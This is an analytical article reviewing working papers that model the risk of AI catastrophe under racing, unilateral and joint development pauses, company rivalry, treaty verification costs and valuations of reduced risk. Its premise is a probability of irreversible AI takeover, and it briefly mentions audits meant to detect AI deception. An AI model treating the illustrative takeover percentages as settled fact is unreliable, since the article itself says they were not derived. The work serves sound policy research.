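Game theory can show when rivals would hold back, but its payoffs are on scales that the modellers choose. In two working papers from November 2026, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to attach probabilities to the same choices by simulating the danger when rivals race, when one holds back, and when all do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) covers a leading country and a follower, while *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) covers three companies in one country.

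These appear to be the only simulations that give catastrophe probabilities for both unilateral and joint restraint. Roussel and colleagues took the probability of a catastrophe as given and calculated how bad it must be before a country pauses. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns AI chips that could help enforce an agreement, contains a simpler calculation. If winning the race is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperating, and racing carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, a country gains by breaking an agreement only if its chance of winning is above 74%. (The figure follows if defeat and catastrophe are both worth nothing, since 0.9 × 1.5 × 0.74 is about 1.) This calculation shows when cooperation is stable but doesn't estimate how much it lowers the risk.

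Gan worked alone, and neither paper has been peer reviewed. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the text, and says he checked all the output. The code may contain mistakes, but the inputs are a bigger concern.

### Where the main inputs come from

Gan took his most important numbers from *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants the United States and China to slow AI development together. A month earlier, the group had published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the two countries agree to do so.

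The August post proposes a safety-case regime, in which independent assessors estimate the risk each company is running and the government caps it. The post includes some numbers "for the sake of example", in which the assessors conclude that at full speed, getting through the takeoff period would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Under the regime, that chance would fall to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China.

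The group did not derive either percentage. It described itself as "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend), and it had spent most of a week on the whole set of proposals. It also estimated, again without showing a calculation, that China is four to eight months behind the United States and would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods.

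Other people's estimates of the danger vary widely. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt also put the risk at 75% for a takeoff with almost no safety effort, but he co-wrote *Plan A*, so his figure is hardly independent support. In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5% to 10%. These estimates concern different events and periods. Gan treats 75% as the top of a range and recalculates some of his results at 25%.

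The 40% matters at least as much as the 75%, because it determines how quickly delay makes AI safer. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, with ordinary safety research continuing, would achieve what the AI Futures Project expected of its safety-case regime, and he solved for the rate of safety learning that makes this true. But the group was describing a different policy, a cap on risk throughout the takeoff period. Every result below depends on the value of a month's delay, which Gan therefore derived from an illustrative number meant for another policy.

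### How the model works

Capability, F, is 0 when AI automates machine learning engineering and 1 when it surpasses human scientists in every domain. Progress between the two depends on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use. Total compute, K, doubles every six months whatever the policy. At full speed, developers give 45% of it to customers, 50% to research on capabilities and 5% to research on safety. If x is the share for capability research, F grows each month by

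φ(F) × √(xK).

The pace of progress depends on the square root of research compute, so four times as much compute only doubles the pace. The factor φ(F) is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold over the takeoff period because better models help build their successors. At full speed, capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and three more to reach the end.

Safety research adds 0.086 a month to a stock of knowledge, S, when it gets 5% of compute. Half of this learning needs no compute of its own. The other half grows with the square root of safety research's share of compute, so quadrupling the share from 5% to 20% makes learning 1.5 times as fast.

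The model has two kinds of hazard. State hazard comes from using a model at its current capability, so it accumulates month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties, so it accumulates as capability rises. Safety knowledge reduces both, so the hazard per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × monthly growth of F] × e^(−S),

where h and k both rise with capability. A year of ordinary safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level by about 0.36. If H is the total hazard over the takeoff period, the catastrophe probability is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to H = 1.39.

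Gan assigned three quarters of that total to the second half of the capability scale, which a country at full speed crosses in three months. With his parameters, the hazard rises from about 0.5% a month at the start to about 120% a month at the end, a rate at which the average wait for a catastrophe is less than a month.

An early pause is therefore very effective. During a 12-month pause at the first milestone, the existing model adds only about 0.02 to the total hazard, while safety research reduces the remaining hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. The new total is 0.51, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 40%, as the calibration requires.

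The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, which closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month. Diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at first but fades as the gap narrows. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed a, the gap is G and the diffusion rate is δ, it catches a halted leader after

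ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

This is longer than the original lead, because at the end the follower advances only through its own slow research. Gan chose the parameters to reproduce a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up, so the 81% follows from those two judgments and is not a measurement. In the simpler version with constant speeds, diffusion's share would be 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. He also assumed that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's full-speed rate.

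### Pausing alone and pausing together

The results depend heavily on the closure rule, the assumption about when the danger ends. Under Gan's main rule, the first country to complete the takeoff period ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI to intervene against the other country's. Under the alternative, the second country stays dangerous until it completes the period too. The table shows the probability of a catastrophe anywhere. A dash means Gan gives no figure.

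| What the countries do | First arrival ends the danger, 18-month takeoff | First arrival ends the danger, 36-month takeoff | Both must finish, 18-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 87% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for about 12 months | 29% | 49% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | – | – |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 26% | 79% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% | – |
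| Both pause for 48 months | 1.5% | – | – |

In the first column, a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the risk by 51 percentage points. If the follower pauses for the same 12 months, the risk falls by only 2 more points. The follower accounts for just 10 of the 29 points left after the leader's pause, since it starts behind and the leader's arrival ends the danger from both countries. Most of those 10 points remain after a short joint pause because the follower resumes when the pause ends.

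Coordination adds much more when the pause is longer. A leader acting alone has to restart after 12 months or the follower overtakes it. Two countries that stop together can continue the pause, and a 36-month joint pause lowers the risk to 2.3%, which is 27 percentage points below the leader's best effort alone. The AI Futures Project had reached the same view without a simulation, estimating that domestic rules could gain about a year and international agreements "years and potentially decades". Gan took the one-year limit from the AI Futures Project's post, so his result doesn't independently confirm its estimate.

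The 36-month joint pause is worth 78 points if both countries would otherwise race, and 27 if the leader would otherwise pause alone for as long as it could. We can't tell from Gan's simulation which baseline is right, because its follower never reacts to the leader. In the game he builds on the simulation, he assumes that both countries race unless they have an agreement. Yet a leader that believed the simulation's probabilities would have a strong selfish reason to pause alone. When Gan put them into the game, the leader preferred staying paused to racing for the first six months, even while the follower advanced.

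However, few governments would risk pausing alone for the full 12 months. The follower catches up just as that pause ends, so the leader would have to know the catch-up time almost to the month. A leader that allowed a safety margin would pause for less time, and a joint pause would then add more than the table shows.

Much of a pause's benefit depends on what developers do during it. In Gan's simulated pauses, the leader moves its capability research budget into safety, which speeds up learning by a factor of about 2.2 by his formula. If the leader instead used all its compute to serve customers, the risk after a 12-month pause by the leader alone would be 71% rather than 29%. A treaty that only stopped capability research could therefore achieve far less than the table implies.

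The figures for long pauses are the least certain because they depend on the assumption that three years of research on comparatively weak models would keep making much stronger ones safer, without slowing down. Some problems may not appear until the stronger models exist. If research stalled after the first year, most of the gain from coordination would disappear, because it comes from the second and third years.

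Compute also keeps growing during a pause. Under Gan's capability equation, a leader that restarts after 36 months needs only another 3.6 months to complete the takeoff period, instead of 18. The AI Futures Project calls this unused compute "dry tinder" and fears a very fast takeoff when an agreement collapses. It proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to address this. In Gan's model, the speed adds no risk, because step hazard depends on how far capability rises, not how quickly. If a jump of that size within four months is dangerous in itself, 2.3% is too low.

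Because of the same growth in compute, a pause delays the leader by less than the pause's own length. The leader completes the takeoff period only about five months later with a 12-month pause than with none, and about 22 months later with a 36-month pause. Companies that expected a pause might buy fewer chips, however, which would lengthen the delay. The catastrophe probabilities don't account for the downsides of delay, which is why a 48-month pause scores better than a 36-month one.

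The risk is higher if both countries must finish. The leader's pause lowers it only from 99% to 94%, because the follower still goes through the dangerous stage with its weaker safety knowledge. A 24-month joint pause lowers it to 79%. Improving the follower's safety knowledge helps far more. If the follower learns as fast as the leader does at full speed, the leader's 12-month pause leaves a risk of 62%. With the same pause, the risk is 47% if the follower keeps its own slower programme but adopts half of the leader's safety progress. The leader could publish that knowledge without a treaty, although it can't make the follower use it. In a race, however, adopting the leader's knowledge lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%, because the knowledge needs time to accumulate before it can help.

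A slower takeoff makes coordination more valuable. With a 36-month takeoff period, the leader can still pause for only about 12 months, and the risk is 49% even if it pauses at the best moment, 15 months in. A 36-month joint pause lowers the risk to 10.3%, which is 39 percentage points less. The AI Futures Project's own forecasts for this period have medians of nine to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so 36 months is well within the range.

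If the leader would pause even without a treaty, coordination accounts for only about a third of the total reduction in risk under Gan's main assumptions. The share is half with the slower takeoff, and three quarters if both countries must finish (for a 24-month joint pause). The gain in percentage points also depends on the starting risk. If the risk is 25% when the leader develops alone at full speed, it is 28% when the two countries race, so no agreement could reduce it by more than 28 points.

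### Domestic rules when the other country races

A pause is a blunt rule, so Gan also simulated several other rules proposed by the AI Futures Project, for a leader whose rival keeps racing. Compute floors require companies to reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety, leaving 5% for capability research. A research-model lag lets companies use only older models to help with AI research (the AI Futures Project suggested a nine-month lag). A risk ceiling caps the danger per month.

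| Rule in the leading country | Catastrophe starts with the leader | Catastrophe starts with the follower | Total, first arrival ends the danger | Total, both must finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% | 94% |
| Compute floors (5% research, 25% safety) | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% |
| 25% safety share, research unchanged | 41% | 16% | 57% | 99% |
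| Research-model lag | 51% | 36% | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

If the leader had no follower, the ceiling would lower the risk from 75% to 65%, and the lag would lower it to 68%. But when a follower is racing, both rules raise the global risk above 80%, the risk in an unrestrained race.

The timing of the delay explains the reversal. Under a risk ceiling, the leader moves quickly through the early stages, where the hazard is low, and slows down near the top. While it waits there, the follower nearly catches up, partly by learning from the leader. Both countries then have extremely capable models, and the follower has weaker safety knowledge. At the end of the scale, having such a model in use carries a state hazard of about 60% a month given the leader's safety knowledge after 18 months, and more than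 twice that given the follower's. Compute floors instead spread the delay over the whole takeoff period. Some of the waiting happens early, when it adds little risk, and the leader reaches the end before the follower has spent long at the top.

Floors can also be too strict. If the leader cuts research to 0.85% of compute, the smallest share that keeps it ahead, its takeoff period lasts 47 months. The leader then causes a catastrophe in only 4% of cases, but the follower does in 64%. If both countries must finish, this slow approach still does better than the other rules in the table, at 67%, because the follower completes its takeoff at about the same time. It even beats the 24-month joint pause, although by then the leader has no lead left.

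Gan's ranking is the opposite of what the AI Futures Project recommended three months earlier. The group considered a risk ceiling the best of its options if assessors could do the job well, because it slows development late. It argued that an extra month is worth more at that stage because smarter AI can help with safety research. Gan leaves this out of the calibration, in which a month of safety research produces the same amount of knowledge at every capability level. The AI Futures Project also intended to relax the ceiling if China sped up. It conceded that spending more time at lower capability levels might be better where companies can't stop others from stealing or copying their models, which is the situation Gan simulates.

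The mechanism is plausible wherever a rival learns from the leader. However, the 97% figure is a weak reason to reject risk ceilings until someone repeats the simulation with safety research that improves along with the models. It also does not count against a joint ceiling, which would slow the follower as well. Coordination could be especially valuable if a rule is harmful when one country adopts it and useful when both do, but Gan reports no simulation of a ceiling that binds both countries.

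The leader could also gain time by protecting its secrets. Halving the rate of diffusion would let it pause for 15 months instead of 12 and lower the risk from 29% to 18%. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip restrictions might do, would lower the risk to 24%. Each of these unilateral measures would reduce risk by more than a joint 12-month pause, which would reduce it by 2 percentage points. Gan did not model the measures' costs or feasibility.

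### Three companies in one country

In the paper on companies, Gan calculates the rivals' choices instead of fixing them in advance. Three companies each pick a constant share of compute for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Otherwise, each keeps its business, and one wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds of winning the prize against that rival by 2.5.

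A company slows down if the hazard that another month of delay removes, V, is large enough. If the companies chose one pace together, they would accept another month whenever V was at least r, the cost of waiting for their profits, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. The prize would not matter, since one of them wins it at any common pace. A company acting alone requires

V ≥ 3r + 2κπ,

where π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5) and κ measures how much a head start counts (0.075 a month). The first term is 3r because the company counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds. The second is what it gains by getting ahead of its two rivals. Together they come to about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle for a common decision.

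Gan chose κ without using data, setting it so that racing companies would put 50% of compute into research, the pace to which he had already assigned the 75% risk. The model adds estimates of how that risk changes under other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
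| All three race, with a 25% safety share | 75% | about 16 months | 53.6% |
| One company slows down, the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 69 and about 20 months | 57% |
| Common rule on pace, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule on pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

When companies in the model are required to spend 25% of their compute on safety, they partly offset the benefit by putting the remaining 75% into capability research and leaving none for customers. The model exaggerates this effect because it gives companies no income from customers during the takeoff period, while real companies would be reluctant to shut their services. If a common rule also sets the pace, the same safety share lowers the risk to 4.1%.

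The common rule on pace achieves its gain of 69 percentage points over racing by making everyone wait almost six years. If the companies will accept a delay of no more than 12 months, the best common rule leaves a 47% risk, and the gain falls to 28 points. The gain also depends on the starting risk. If that is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a gain of 21 points.

If one company alone slows to the common pace, the risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. More moderate restraint shows a similar pattern. If one company cuts its research to 10% of compute, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do so. Its rivals slow down slightly in response, but they still produce most of the risk.

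The two-country model gives a very different result. In its main version, the leader's pause alone achieves 96% of what a joint pause of equal length would. The three companies are equals and each accounts for a third of the hazard, whereas the follower country starts behind, relies on the leader for most of its progress, and causes little of the danger before the leader finishes. The gain from coordinating rules of equal length should therefore be larger between countries that are close in capability. If China's own research catches up with America's, the three-company model may become the better guide to that gain.

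One government could end this race without a treaty by imposing the common rule on its own companies. But in the simulation of countries, a leader that held its companies to a research share of 0.06% would lose its lead to the foreign follower after about 14 months. The best constant research share that keeps it ahead is 2.5%, and the global risk is then 57% (with the safety share still at 5%). The gap between 57% and 5.8% gives a rough idea of how much risk foreign competition adds when the leading country would like to go slowly. It is probably an upper bound on how much a joint rule could reduce the risk, because the 5.8% assumes that there is no follower.

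Gan also found a way to slow the companies without limiting their pace directly. If each published its findings on capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and all would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. He presents this as an ideal case. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### The White House Accord in the model

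Gan used the company model to assess the White House Accord of September 2026. The signatories (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) promised four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The Accord contains no penalties and no limit on the pace of development.

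In the model, it does not slow the race. Each company still gains as much by speeding up as before, so all three still put half of their compute into research. A separate promise to go slower would not hold either, because each company would do better by breaking it. If only one company kept the promise, the risk would be the 57% in the table.

The audits could still lower the risk by increasing safety work. If they pushed every company's safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall to 53.6%, but nothing in the Accord requires such an increase. Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If the research produced 25% more knowledge and the companies kept their pace, the risk would fall to 63%. But the companies would respond to the extra safety by speeding up, and the risk would end at 66%.

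Gan acknowledges that he does not model how well the monitoring would work. An auditor who persuaded a board to withdraw a dangerous model would reduce the hazard directly, without any change in research shares, but the companies in his model do not have that option. His conclusion about pace is more solid because it assumes only that companies still profit from arriving first. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. That would make the audits compulsory but still let each company develop as fast as it liked.

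## How much of the gain verification and cheating take away

The simulated pauses lower the risk only if both countries actually stop. In a real agreement, the gain must cover the cost of inspections, and each country must be better off complying than cheating. Gan added a game-theoretic model to his simulation to find out when both conditions hold. His results also show how much of the gain remains after monitoring costs.

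He chose the payoffs himself. He says no evidence guides the two most important ones, the value of survival and the value of strategic control, and he calls the rest illustrative. The results show how risk, cost and temptation interact, but the dates below are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

### Four payoffs

Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control over AI is worth another 4. A country that successfully breaks the agreement gets all of the control; otherwise, each country expects half. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe would wipe out the value of both survival and control. The chance of one is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race.

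| What a country does | What its rival does | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breaks out (advances secretly) | Pauses | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Races | Races | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waits | Advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and each get 1.0. If both keep to a pause, each gains another 1.5, of which 0.9 comes from lower risk (a 30-percentage-point reduction multiplied by a value of 3) and 0.6 from money not spent on the race. Each 0.1 increase in the cost of pausing reduces the gain by 0.1, and the gain would reach zero at a cost of 1.7.

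### The price of deterrence

Before the pause, the leader proposes a monitoring intensity, m, the average number of findings inspectors would make per month if a country were cheating. Each country pays 27m in advance. If inspectors discover a breach in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get the race payoff of 1.0. Otherwise, the cheater gets 3.2 and its rival gets 0.6.

"In time" means within the response window, w, which is how long a country has to act on a rival's secret breach before the breach becomes decisive. If the follower breaches, the leader has until the follower catches up, which takes 12 months at the start of a pause. If the leader breaches, Gan simply assumes that the follower has 12 months.

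A cheater escapes discovery for the whole window with probability e^(−mw). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, or m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.0319, or one finding every 31 months on average. At that minimum, a cheater has a 32% chance of being discovered in time, which makes cheating no better than complying.

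The other limit is that neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause. The monitoring cost, 27m, can therefore be at most 1.5, which limits m to 0.0556. With a window of w months, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating costs 27 × 0.383/w, which is 6.89/w as a share of the gain. A 12-month window therefore uses up 57% of the gain. If the window is shorter than 6.89 months, monitoring costs more than the whole gain, and both countries would rather race.

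Deterrence in this sense is a low bar, since a country that cheated anyway, perhaps because its leaders misjudged the odds, would succeed 68% of the time. Catching half of all breaches in time would cost each country 1.56, which is more than the gain. Catching 90%, which a legislature might well demand before ratifying the treaty, would cost 5.2.

The calculation also assumes that a government acts on what inspectors find. In a text hostile to arms control in general, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, argued that the US government is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" an opponent's breaches because it wants to protect the negotiating process. In the calculation, if a country responded to only half the breaches it discovered, the monitoring needed to deter its rival would cost 2.3, and there would be no agreement.

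### A window that closes

Because compute keeps growing during a pause, a follower that starts cheating later can close the same gap in capability faster.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff after monitoring costs | Share of the gain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.638 | 43% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 | 33% |
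| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 | 20% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 | 3% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 | None |

Each country gets 1.0 without an agreement, so by month 24 both would refuse to pay for the monitoring. They would still agree to it up to month 18.9, just over halfway through the proposed 36-month pause. The timing is bad because most of the simulated gain from coordination comes in the second and third years.

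The date moves a long way when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

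(After month 31.8 the pause is due to end before a cheater could catch up, so the game no longer applies.)

Matched safety research makes cooperation more valuable. The agreement commits the follower to doing as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that too. In the simulation, this cuts the risk left after a 36-month joint pause by about a third. Gan applied the same cut to the 10% risk in the game, which raises the payoff from cooperating to 2.6 and lowers the shortest workable window from 6.89 months to 5.44. The benefit disappears if checking the research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

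Besides its financial cost, cooperation may create security risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that some safety work, such as testing whether models can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, involves security secrets that could leak to the other side.

The game can still end in a race even while the agreement can hold, as in a trust game. But it may exaggerate the follower's temptation to cheat, because it treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits out all 36 months still loses, since the leader restarts and finishes first in month 39.6. Cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it against the leader immediately.

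### Close rivals and greater danger

The follower would take 12 months to catch up because it relies on the leader's discoveries. A follower that was also six months behind, but had as much compute as the leader and used only its own research, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, so an agreement could not start. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

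If the countries are level, a cheater is ahead at once, so whether an agreement can hold depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. No agreement is possible if six months is enough, but one can hold until month 12.4 if it takes 12 months. The simulations suggest that coordination also adds most when rivals are close.

An agreement also fails sooner when the prize is unequal. If the leader would win 60% of the control in an open race, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement fails after month 2.9, compared with month 25.7 if the leader would win only 45%.

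Greater danger can make an agreement harder to sustain. The game's risks are much milder than the simulation's. With the simulation's figures, including its 80% risk from a race, a leader that discovered a breach would have to join a race it would probably not survive. The control it could win back would be worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, less than the 0.6 it saves by staying paused. It would not restart, so even perfect monitoring would not deter cheating. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the threat to restart becomes credible, but by month 10.4 the window is too short. The agreement can therefore hold only between those two dates, and the game includes no way to get the countries through the first six months.

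### Inspections that give away secrets

Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argued that this spending is usually the smallest drawback of verification, because inspectors are cheap compared with an arms race. The larger problem is that an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also show the inspecting country what to attack.

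In their model, monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring country would rather exploit what it has learnt than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions. If inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the countries could make the monitoring as thorough as they needed.

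Iraq is the most severe example of this problem. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of presidential palaces and of the office that guarded Saddam Hussein. Inspecting these sites could have proved Iraq's compliance, but it could also have helped the United States overthrow him, and the CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not aircraft, which would have required inspections. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in the Cold War. The arms races in their three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though the trade-off didn't necessarily cause all of that spending.

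Their argument suggests that the game's figure of 27 could be too high or too low. At the start of the pause, monitoring costs each country 0.86, more than the 0.8 it would spend on developing AI in a full race. But inspectors and cameras should cost far less than the data centres they watch. If the unit cost were a tenth of what Gan assumes, monitoring would take only 6% of the gain at the start. On the other hand, a government that feared losing its best models or its military secrets might put the figure well above 27.

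AI looks difficult by these standards, because the same chips serve customers, research and armed forces, often in one building. The 1987 treaty that abolished land-based intermediate-range missiles is a hopeful precedent. Negotiators gave up the demand for inspections anywhere at any time, and devised a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a similar ideal for AI, in which both sides can demonstrate compliance while keeping their most important secrets.

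### What inspectors of AI could do

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a country's declaration of its nuclear material is correct and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) builds on that approach. Completeness is probably harder to check for AI. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight treaty proposals that rely on controlling AI chips. They think inspectors could already keep declared chips within the rules, by shutting down a data centre if necessary, and could track new chips because so few companies make them. Hidden chips get harder to find as dangerous models need less compute. More countries and groups can then break the agreement, and enforcement costs more.

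The game holds the cost of monitoring fixed while the time to respond shrinks, but according to Koopmanschap and Barten, that cost could rise during the same months, making the problem worse. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, so legal and political obstacles would add to the difficulty.

Current verification methods are good enough to begin with. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites Brundage and colleagues' judgment that the most demanding audits, designed to detect active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

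Much less work has been done on estimating the costs of verification than on its technical methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) looks for cost-effective measures that governments could introduce within about a year, but it assesses costs by judgment rather than with a formal model. It also deals with export controls, a narrower task than verifying a pause. Little evidence is available to check the game's monitoring cost, even though an agreement lasts for most of the pause if that cost is halved and never starts if it is doubled.

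### Treaties without an enforcer

No court can force a country to join a treaty or keep one. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies agreements that countries join and keep only out of self-interest. In both of its models, when many countries shared the problem, such agreements could achieve little more than countries acting separately.

The earlier example, in which countries choose a strictness s without rivalry, shows why. Let ten identical countries share the risk. Treaty members choose the strictness that is best for the group, and every other country chooses alone. In a treaty with four members, each has a welfare of 14, in units of h²/c. A member that leaves saves 7.5 in costs and loses only 6 in safety, so its welfare rises to 15.5. Members keep leaving until three remain, and three is also where the treaty ends up with more than ten countries.

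| Countries sharing the risk | Gain if all cooperate | Largest stable treaty | Gain from that treaty | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 members | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 6 | 3 members | 6 | 100% |
| 10 | 405 | 3 members | 48 | 12% |
| 20 | 3,610 | 3 members | 108 | 3% |

A treaty can still attract every country if it requires little. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), called such treaties "broad but shallow" and pointed out that members then free ride by all doing too little. Many signatories and good compliance are therefore weak evidence of a large gain. The non-binding September 2026 call for control of frontier models fits this pattern.

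Barrett also found that cooperation is often hardest when it would achieve most. A large gain from cooperating usually means a large temptation to free-ride, which only a stiff penalty can deter, and stiff penalties also hurt the countries that impose them. The leader that is afraid to restart a race with an 80% risk has the same problem. Penalties are more credible when they also benefit the countries that impose them. Barrett argued that the ozone treaty's threat to restrict trade with non-members was credible mainly because members worried that production would otherwise move to those countries. A ban on selling AI chips to countries outside a treaty might likewise be credible because it would also protect the members' lead.

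### Repeated dealings and cheaper monitoring

The game has a single round, but governments that sign a treaty expect to keep dealing with each other. Gan accepts that repeated renewal could make agreement easier. If a cheater, successful or not, also loses later cooperation worth 0.35, complying is worth 2.85 and the monitoring needed to deter cheating falls by more than half. If later cooperation is worth 0.7, nobody gains by cheating even without monitoring. This agrees with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that firms that watch each other's progress can sustain a slower pace.

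In theory, patient countries that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain full cooperation, but Barrett showed that this may fail among three or more countries if they can renegotiate after one breaks the agreement. An agreement between the United States and China alone avoids this problem, at least until other countries can build equally dangerous models.

Repetition discourages cheating much less if a single breach could give a country lasting control over AI, because that country would no longer need its rival's cooperation. Repetition is therefore better at sustaining rules on testing and reporting, where a breach brings a modest advantage, than at sustaining a pause just before a decisive technology.

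Better monitoring would help in both cases. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that effective verification could help bring about agreements, as it has before, and that several imperfect methods could work together. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that two adversaries must be open to a deal before it is worth asking how to enforce one. In the game, willingness and verification are connected because a government will pay for monitoring only up to what it expects to gain. If the risk of developing AI at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the threat to restart is credible from the first day, but a pause is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 5.3.

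## Putting a money value on lower risk and on delay

Gan had no evidence for the value of survival in his agreement game, but economists have a standard method for pricing a risk of death. They can use it to convert a lower probability of catastrophe into a sum of money and compare that sum with the cost of slower progress.

### The price of a small risk

The value of a statistical life is what a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, without knowing whose. US agencies use roughly that figure when they write safety rules, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025).

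At $10 million per life, cutting a person's risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000 (0.01 × $10 million). That is more than a year's income, since American GDP per head is about $85,000. But the lower risk protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years. Spread over that time, the $100,000 is $2,500 a year, or about 3% of income.

This conversion assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone, but many people might survive the one in Gan's simulation. If it killed half the population, a point would be worth $50,000. If it killed nobody but permanently halved everyone's consumption, a point would be worth about $22,000, using the formula for satisfaction below.

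The method also counts only what living people would pay for their own safety, and leaves out future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even on this narrow basis, so the case doesn't depend on longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. When several countries share the gain, a world total in dollars mostly reflects what the rich would pay, because people in poorer countries have less money to spend on safety. Expressing the gain as a percentage of consumption partly avoids this problem.

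### Large risks

Multiplying the reduction in risk by $10 million per life stops making sense when the risk is large. Estimates of the value of life come from small risks, where the payment barely changes how people live. At $10 million per life, a 27-percentage-point cut in risk would be worth $2.7 million per person, or 32 years of GDP per head. To pay that over 40 years, an average American, who consumes about $56,000 a year, would have to give up 121% of that amount every year.

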